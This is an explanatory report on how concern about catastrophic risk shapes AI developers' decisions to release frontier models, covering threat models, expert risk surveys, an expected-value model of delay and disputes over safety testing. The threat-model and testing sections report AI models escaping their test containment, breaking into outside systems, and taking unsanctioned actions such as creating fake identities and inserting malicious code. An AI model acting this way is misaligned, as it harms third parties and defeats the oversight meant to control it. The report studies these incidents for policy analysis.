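# How concern about catastrophic risk divides AI developers over releasing models

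## What is decided when an AI model is released, and what counts as catastrophic risk

The companies that build the most capable AI models disagree, with each other and among their own staff, about whether to release those models, when, and to whom. Much of the disagreement comes from different views of how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, that by November 2026 many employees at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models.

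Releasing a model means giving people outside the developer access to it. Developers can do this gradually, and they make other decisions before any outsider sees the model. Each step leaves them less able to change their minds.

### From training to published weights

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, uses the scale of training as its criterion. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

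The first decision is whether to start or continue training, which OpenAI now treats as a safety decision in its own right. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. A developer can pause at this stage, resume later or delete the weights. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Deleting the weights leaves nothing behind unless someone has already stolen a copy or the model has already acted outside its test environment.

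The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use the model for real work, including AI research. SB 53 does not count this as deploying a model, a term it reserves for access by third parties, but it still requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. A company can cut off its employees' access at once, but undoing the model's work is harder, because by then its code may be running throughout the company and its research may have shaped the next model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the worst version of this problem, in which an AI system working inside an AI company manipulates the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety.

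Developers usually give a small number of outsiders access first. Some are testers, and SB 53 does not count access given mainly for evaluation as deployment. Others are chosen customers. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with approval customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). With a short list of users, the developer knows who has the model, can watch what they do with it and can end their access.

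General access lets anyone with an account send requests to the model and receive replies, while the weights stay on servers the developer controls. Most safeguards against misuse depend on this arrangement. In October 2024 plans kept on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described checks on who gets access, automatic filters that screen requests and replies in real time, slower monitoring for patterns of abuse, and a rapid response to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions. After launch, a developer can tighten these safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. But it cannot take back an answer that a user has saved, and withdrawing a model is expensive once customers have built products on it.

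Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and they cannot reverse this. The weights are an ordinary computer file that people can copy, share and run on their own machines, where the developer sees neither the requests nor the replies. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. If the developer later finds a danger that its tests missed, it can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but every existing copy will keep working. Theft of the weights has the same effect, so companies count protection against theft among their safeguards even for models they never intend to publish. Someone who expects tests to miss dangers can therefore accept general access to a model, where the company can still correct a mistake, but oppose publishing its weights.

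### Two definitions of catastrophe, and a third without numbers

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the "death of, or serious injury to ...", or to property damage or loss of over $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. Read literally, the definition excludes a cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model step by step.

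The legislators also excluded information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind, such as a textbook. A developer therefore cannot rely on this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot already provides the information. This matters because many arguments for release rest on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what would exist anyway given the models others have released or soon will.

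Companies define catastrophic risk for themselves in safety frameworks, which are written policies that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the term "severe harm", which means the "death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That threshold is at least 40 times higher than California's in casualties and 200 times higher in money. The figures may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). For legal purposes, OpenAI keeps a separate *Frontier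 Governance Framework*, which uses California's numbers and acknowledges that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently.

Anthropic gives no figure for "catastrophic risk" and uses the phrase in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It handles statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. If an unsupervised model carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property and hurt nobody, the attack would be a catastrophe under California law, fall well short of severe harm under OpenAI's definition, and probably not qualify under Anthropic's. Two people who disagree about whether a model poses "catastrophic risk" may therefore expect the same outcome but define the term differently.

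None of these definitions covers the ordinary failings of chatbots, such as wrong answers or offensive remarks. Those harms can be serious, and companies work on them under other policies. Anthropic, for example, points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. A developer can count wrong answers after launch and correct the model, but with catastrophic risks it may need to act before any harm occurs. OpenAI tracks a danger under its framework only if, among other conditions, the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it accepts that such dangers may require safeguards against things that have never happened. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, likewise covers only risks that arise at the frontier of capability and leaves bias, privacy and copyright to other assessments.

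### Four threat models

A threat model is an account of how a particular harm could happen. Four threat models recur in disputes over release. For each, developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

The worry about biological and chemical weapons is that a model could supply expertise that most would-be attackers lack. OpenAI sets two thresholds for this risk. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical agent, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the upper one, Critical, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could complete the whole process of making one without human intervention. The lower threshold has already affected releases. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025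 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices, though it had not shown that the models gave such help.

Real-world evidence is better for cyberattacks than for the other risks. Security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations. A model's skill at finding flaws also helps defenders, who can repair them first, so withholding the model hinders defenders as well as attackers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it could discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

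Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The usual suspected cause is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. A small-scale example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and had reduced their safeguards to measure the full extent of those skills. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. But the test called for hacking, so the incident is better evidence of weak containment than of a model with hostile aims.

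The fourth threat model concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The danger is indirect, since faster research could bring on the other three dangers before people can prepare for them. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI research done by AI plausibly accounts for a doubling in the rate of progress. In the company's illustration, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an effective gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

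This has been difficult to measure in practice. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those judgments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Withholding a model protects against some of these threats more than others. It denies access to a novice who wants to use the model to make a weapon. But the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were unreleased, and AI research by AI takes place inside the developer. For these two dangers, earlier decisions about training and internal deployment matter at least as much as the decision to release.

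### Who takes part, and what they argue over

Safety researchers test models for dangerous capabilities, design safeguards and write up the results. Product teams turn the model into something customers can use and have launch dates to meet. Executives weigh both teams' concerns and normally make the decision. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Outside testers examine some models before launch, and SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent of their involvement.

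Much of the argument over releasing a model ends up in a risk report, in which a developer publishes its assessment of the risk from its models and its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic made such reports a requirement in February 2026. Each is supposed to explain how the models' capabilities, the threat models and the safeguards fit together, estimate the overall risk, and say whether the benefits to the world justify it. The result is better read as an argument than as a measurement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that the field has no stable scientific consensus and that emerging safety practices often fit poorly with established methods of risk management.

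SB 53 requires a large developer to publish such a framework and comply with it, but sets no level of risk above which release is illegal. New York and Illinois also have frontier safety laws. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the sponsors of those laws joined SB 53's in calling for the companies to agree on a slower pace.

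### How outsiders learn about internal disputes

Published reports give a company's settled position. What employees thought beforehand is known mainly from testimony, signed statements and anonymous reporting.

Sworn testimony, in court or before a legislature, deserves the most weight on matters of fact because the witness is named, faces questions and can be punished for lying. But it often comes late, and from people who have left the company and may be in conflict with it.

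In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote, as quoted in a California State Assembly bill analysis, that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The letter shows that some insiders held this view, but not how many colleagues disagreed, and people write open letters to persuade.

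Anonymous reporting is often the only way to hear from current employees, who may fear for their jobs, but it is also the hardest to check. The two dozen sources behind the November 2026 account were described as "familiar with the internal debates", which could include people who never worked at either company, and "many employees" doesn't give a number. Such reports are reasonable evidence that a dispute exists and of what people are arguing about, but poor evidence of how large each side is.

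Companies reply under their own names, but they have a known interest in the matter. California prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. The summaries of internal risk that they send to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and the public cannot request them.

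## How a belief about catastrophic risk becomes a position on release

Someone who thinks AI could well cause a catastrophe may still want to release the next model. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned in interviews a probability of about 10–25% that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad (their "p(doom)"), and all three have kept building it. This is not necessarily inconsistent, because a position on release also depends on how much a delay would lower the risk, how bad the catastrophe would be, what would be lost by waiting, and whether a rival would cause the same harm anyway.

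### What AI researchers estimate

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In autumn 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results. Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The broadest asked how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median among the 1,321 people who answered it was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Using the same data, Kauk (2026) calculated in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers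 ran from 0% to 70%. Respondents whose question mentioned humans' inability to control AI gave a median of 10%.

In the same survey, these estimates were only loosely related to views on the pace of AI development. Asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% of respondents chose a slower pace than the current one, 27% the current pace and 39% a faster one. Many researchers who saw a real chance of extinction evidently did not want AI progress to slow.

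*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives more recent forecasts, made in May and June 2026. A panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. If progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures were 1% and 10%. The median expert thought smaller disasters were far more likely, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people, a casualty threshold close to California's, or do $100 billion of damage.

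Estimates of the risk vary with who is asked and how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member at a public event on the subject at Harvard University chose the range from 40% to 60%. The 2022 study also found that college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question's format. They gave much lower figures when they first saw the odds of some other rare events.

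Some scientists object to such questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts survey and declined to take part. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) avoided probabilities for similar reasons in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. In mid-2024 they asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. On a separate question, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

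These answers are compatible with a 5% median for extinction, because a researcher can believe that figure and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also gives good reason to doubt that people who were already alarmed drove its results. The median was the same 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The surveys are strong evidence that concern about extinction extends well beyond a few activists, but weak evidence of how large the risk is, because nobody has a record of predicting such events correctly.

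Both surveys also predate the incidents of 2026, and some people inside the companies now give higher figures. In September, the newsletter The Peak reported that Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, saw a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Fortune (2026) compared this with the 10% median for loss of control in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. But the survey question set no deadline, so Hubinger's ten-year figure is considerably more alarming.

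### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off a misbehaving system, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. They also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they preferred more caution.

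Views on the off switch illustrate how a technical belief shapes a position on timing. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, where 1 means strongly disagree and 5 means strongly agree. Those who wanted nobody ever to build AGI averaged 1.8. A developer can easily correct a mistaken release if the off switch always works, but has to make the right decision before release if a model might resist or evade it.

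Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different aims will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field infers that explaining the basic concepts more clearly would help. But the causation could run the other way, since people who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it. The sample was also small and included only about ten safety researchers.

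### A simple model of delay

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can release it now or in t months. On a simple expected-value calculation, waiting is better when

(p0 − p1) × L × (1 − r) > c × t

Here p0 is the chance of catastrophe if the developer releases now, p1 is the chance if it waits, and L is the loss a catastrophe would cause. r is the chance that a rival's release would cause the same harm anyway, so multiplying by (1 − r) leaves only the harm that the delay would prevent. c is the loss from each month of waiting, in the same units as L.

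Let L = 1,000 and c = 1, so that a catastrophe is as bad as 1,000 months, or about 83 years, of waiting. The proposed delay is three months and no rival is close, so t = 3, r = 0 and the harm from waiting is 3. Ana thinks the delay would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, a gain of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so Ana waits. Ben thinks it would cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, a gain of 1, so Ben releases. Ana then hears that a rival has a similar model almost ready and sets r at 0.8. The gain falls to 10 × 0.2 = 2, so Ana releases too, even though Ana's estimate of the risk is still ten times Ben's.

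| Person | Risk without delay | Risk with delay | r | Gain from waiting | Cost of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 1% | 0 | 10 | 3 | Wait |
| Ben | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 3 | Release |
| Ana, with a rival close behind | 2% | 1% | 0.8 | 2 | 3 | Release |
| Cleo | 20% | 19.9% | 0 | 1 | 3 | Release |

Cleo is the most frightened of the three, but she doubts that three more months would achieve much, so she releases as readily as Ben. When no rival is close, the choice depends on whether the delay would cut the risk by more than 0.3 percentage points, so the level of risk alone does not determine it. A lab leader with a high p(doom) who keeps releasing models may reason as Cleo does.

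Survey figures are also hard to use in the formula because they cover all future AI, while a release decision concerns one model. Suppose someone expects a 10% chance of catastrophe over the next decade, spread evenly across 50 major releases. Each release then carries a risk of about 0.2%. A three-month delay that removed this risk would gain about 2, which is still less than 3. The answer changes if the danger is concentrated in a few models, or if L is larger. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations will consider an L of 1,000 far too low, and at L = 100,000 even Ben gains 100 by waiting.

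Researchers have seldom tried to measure the reduction, p0 − p1. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest attempt. It surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average was 21.5% if companies and governments carried on as usual and above 10% if they took practical precautions. The implied reduction could be as much as 11 points, but it would come from precautions across society over five years. Delaying one model by a few months would achieve only a small part of it.

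Another study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, covered a single threat, a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Its 46 experts and 22 top forecasters predicted how likely this was in 2028 and how particular AI abilities and safeguards would change that likelihood. The experts expected the risk to rise substantially if models passed certain tests. Such estimates are more useful for a release decision than a general p(doom), because a developer can check whether its own model passes the tests and has the safeguards.

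### What the model leaves out

In an expected-value calculation, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is as bad as losing 10 for certain. Many people reject this equivalence when the loss is irreversible. A company that has waited too long can still release its model, but it can't recall published weights, let alone reverse an extinction. This is a reason to wait even when the expected harm and benefit of release are equal.

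The formula also leaves out who bears the risk. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave developers and governments the most responsibility. One can believe that a company has no right to expose people to more than a certain chance of death without their agreement, whatever the benefits. Regulators of other hazardous industries use limits on tolerable risk, and MIT Sloan's account of the study describes catastrophic risks from AI as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". For someone who accepts such a limit, p0 matters in its own right, and a high r does not justify release, because a rival's willingness to endanger people does not give anyone else permission to do so.

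Third, the formula leaves out learning. It treats the three months as a single block, but a developer can wait one month, see what testing finds and then decide whether to wait longer. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the first month reveals a problem worth two more months of work. The expected loss from waiting is then 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2, well below 3. If fixing such problems accounts for the whole reduction in risk, Ben's gain of 1 is almost as large as the loss. A developer learns much less by waiting if the danger would appear only in wide use.

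Finally, using r means treating rivals' plans as fixed, although a release can change them. A strong new model shows competitors what is possible and pressures them to hurry. They may also train their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. In that case, the release causes some of the harm counted in r as caused by others. Delay can also increase the risk if it sends customers and investors to a less careful company.

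### Arguments that depend on rivals

The marginal-risk argument for release depends on a high value of r. It assumes that a rival has a comparable model or soon will, that the rival will release it with safeguards no better than the company's own, and that the rival's release will cause about as much harm about as soon. If so, a company that holds back loses customers without protecting anyone. Anthropic's policy now takes marginal risk into account.

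The premise about timing is often false. If the rival is three months behind, holding back gives defenders three months to repair software. The value of r also varies with the threat. A second chatbot with the same knowledge of pathogens may add little risk, but a second misaligned model is another chance of losing control. The reasoning can also be circular. Five companies may each set r at 0.8 because the other four might release, and all then release models that each would have held back if the others had. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies cited competitive pressure in *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter summarised in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

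Another argument is that a cautious developer has to stay at the frontier to have influence. This assumes that others will build powerful AI whatever the cautious developer does, that a company without leading models can't do the most relevant safety research or get governments to listen, and that staying at the frontier takes revenue, which comes from releasing models. Anthropic has long justified its own existence in roughly this way. An unnamed investor with a financial interest in the company made a related point to Axios for *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, saying it was not obvious that anyone else in the industry could or would talk frankly about AI's effects.

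This argument has no stopping point, because it supports every release that keeps the company in front, including the next and more dangerous one. A careful company that keeps pace also adds to the pressure on everyone else. The argument would be more convincing if the company said in advance what it would use its influence to achieve and at what level of risk it would give up its place. By September 2026, some leaders were trying to use their influence to slow the whole field. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who believed they could not safely slow the race alone and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. These appeals are some evidence that leading developers use their position to argue for caution, but they do not show that those developers are restraining themselves.

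### Learning, defence and lost benefits

OpenAI has long argued for iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually stronger models so that society can adapt to each before the next arrives. Its argument is partly that millions of users will find problems that a few hundred testers miss. The argument also depends on these problems appearing first in a mild form, on people responding in time, and on what they learn still applying to the next model.

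The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives some support to the idea that mild harms will come first, because its experts thought a disaster that killed dozens of people was far more likely than one that killed a tenth of humanity. The forecasters disagreed about whether people would respond in time. Some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before harm reached the largest scale. Both optimists and pessimists thought that faster progress raised the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Gradual exposure therefore works only if releases are far enough apart, and a company that cites it while shortening the gap between models weakens its case. Developers can also learn some lessons without releasing a model. An unnamed source told Axios that the Hugging Face break-in, which involved unreleased models, began a broader shift in the labs' thinking about safety.

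Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. In a September 2026 statement quoted by Willison (2026), Pachocki wrote that powerful, aligned AI will be necessary to secure infrastructure, protect against rogue AI agents and invent new protective measures. The reasoning is that attackers will eventually get strong models, and that defenders who already have similarly strong models can keep the attackers out.

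However, defenders may benefit less than attackers. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that biological weapons appear much easier to make and use than to defend against. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier development. The balance is less clear in cybersecurity, where defenders can repair flaws first. Even so, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to reach $70 billion if AI progress is rapid, against $46 billion if it is slow. Those who forecast high losses pointed to old computer systems and human error, which a better model does not quickly fix. The defensive argument also supports early access for selected defenders much more strongly than it supports general release. Pachocki warned against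 letting the need for defence become "an excuse for recklessness".

Supporters of open weights took the argument further in a letter that Microsoft organised, also in July 2026. The 235 companies that signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and eventually OpenAI, argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that publishing weights lets a broad community find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Anthropic did not sign. Willison reports that the company's own statement warned of models being misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights. The letter is persuasive about flaws that outsiders can find and owners can repair, but less so about a model's knowledge of weapons, which nobody can remove from copies already downloaded.

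The argument from lost benefits is the simplest. If a model would speed up medical research, some patients would die during a three-month delay who would otherwise have lived, so c can stand for lives as well as revenue. Even Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, list slower benefits among its disadvantages. One reply is that a delay loses a few months of benefits, while a large enough catastrophe would end all future benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster economic growth.

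A second reply applies the marginal-risk argument to benefits as well as harms. If a rival is about to release a similar model, patients and researchers can use that one, so the public loses less from the delay. Ana set r at 0.8 because a rival's model would probably do the same harm. If it would also supply 80% of the same benefits, the loss from waiting falls from 3 to 0.6. The gain is still 2, so Ana should wait after all. The company's lost sales do not shrink in this way, which is one reason its interests and the public's can differ.

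### Doubts about the risk itself

Some people favour release because they think the risk of catastrophe is close to zero. Field contrasts Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is effectively zero, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts it at 99%. Many sceptics regard AI as a tool whose harms come from how people use it. O'Donovan and colleagues think most AI researchers share this view of AI as a "normal" technology. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to concentrate on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

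Scepticism is often milder than this. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

Sceptics are right that estimates of the risk are unreliable. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. But uncertainty about the odds is not a reason to think them negligible, and in the example above Ben needs to be confident that a delay would cut the risk by less than 0.3 points. Recent evidence also counts against the view that AI systems are tools that do only what people ask. Axios reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake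 online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. None of these actions came close to a catastrophe, and the tests themselves involved hacking, but the findings make it harder to assume that people could switch a system off.

Another group of sceptics doubts the companies' motives. A developer that calls its product dangerous also advertises how powerful it is, and strict safety rules may be harder for smaller competitors to meet. But Axios cites a report in The Information that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to curb the talk of doom, which suggests they didn't think it was good for business. Employees have also issued warnings as they left, when they had less reason to promote the company's products. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

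Coxon's statement is better evidence that the fear is sincere than that it is correct. Commercial motives can distort a company's reassurances at least as easily as its warnings, because it earns money from the models it releases and very little from those it withholds.

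## Safety testing: how much time it gets and what its results settle

Before a company releases a frontier model, its staff test the model for the abilities that its safety framework treats as dangerous. These tests are usually the best evidence about that model, but they rarely end the argument over whether to release it. Colleagues who agree on a score can still disagree about whether the testers had enough time to find anything worse, and about what the company should do when the results are unclear.

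### From a test result to a verdict

Testers first choose a threat model, since a test for help with pathogens has little in common with a test for hacking. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes applying red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, to national security threats. People disagree about which attackers to worry about. A model that adds nothing to an expert's knowledge may still help a novice a great deal, and a test built around lone novices may miss the help a model gives to a well-funded group. Testers also cannot test for a threat that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes this dependence on the threat model explicit by including, among the eight claims in its argument about misalignment, the claim that the threat modelling is sufficient.

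Next, testers try to draw out everything the model can do, a step called elicitation. A finished product refuses dangerous requests, so a low score might reflect those refusals rather than a lack of ability. Testers therefore switch off safeguards, supply software tools and allow many attempts. The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a roughly 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Skeptics can still dispute an alarming result by arguing that real attackers will face the safeguards, or a reassuring one by arguing that attackers will have months to find a better method than the testers found in a week.

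Thorough elicitation can also do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to models on general release, and it had internet access, which was then standard in the institute's tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

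Scoring is simple when the model either retrieves the data or doesn't, but it is much harder for biological weapons, because testers can't ask volunteers to build one. Developers instead use substitutes, such as written exams and controlled trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether such tests measure how much a model could help amateurs develop bioweapons. A test exaggerates the danger if a participant writes an excellent plan but lacks the practical skill to carry it out in the laboratory. It can also understate the danger, because a plan with one fatal error may get a low mark even though a persistent attacker would eventually find and fix the error.

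Testers then compare the score with a capability threshold. Most frameworks define thresholds in words, such as "meaningful" help to a novice, so someone has to decide which test to use and what score meets the definition. A cautious developer sets its warning level below that score, to allow for mistakes and for improvements to the model between tests. A wider margin gives earlier warning but also flags more models that are harmless.

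The last step is a written recommendation. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives the test results as a scorecard of risks, according to a July 2024 Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal. A scorecard is quick to read, but it leaves out the choices behind each rating. A rating of "medium" could mean that the model failed most of the tasks, or that the testers didn't have long enough to help it succeed.

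### Disputes over testing time

Complaints about rushed testing predate Anthropic. TIME (2026) reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI, came to think Sam Altman was hurrying products out without enough deliberation and testing. They left and launched Anthropic in 2021 with five co-founders.

The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. It was the company's first major opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date, and testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, told the Post that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through the tests. One of them said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and that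 "we basically failed at the process." William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned that February, also said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a product's shipping date.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team responsible for the tests, also speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough but the timing had been "squeezed". This person described a fallback plan, agreed in April with executives including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed in the preceding weeks and had human evaluators ready in several cities. The launch went ahead in May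 without some multimedia features, which the company held back for further safety work. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

The two sides agree that the tests took a week. Many of the unhappy employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, so the hurry probably didn't lead OpenAI to release a dangerous model. The employees were dismayed that OpenAI seemed to treat a testing procedure it had just adopted as an afterthought. The fallback plan is a reasonable answer to part of this, because it gave OpenAI something else to launch if the results were bad. Tests on an earlier version can also be a good guide to the final one if the developer leaves a wide enough safety margin. But the fallback plan would have helped only if someone had recognised a bad result in time, and the testers had warned the Safety Advisory Group beforehand that it would have little time to analyse their findings.

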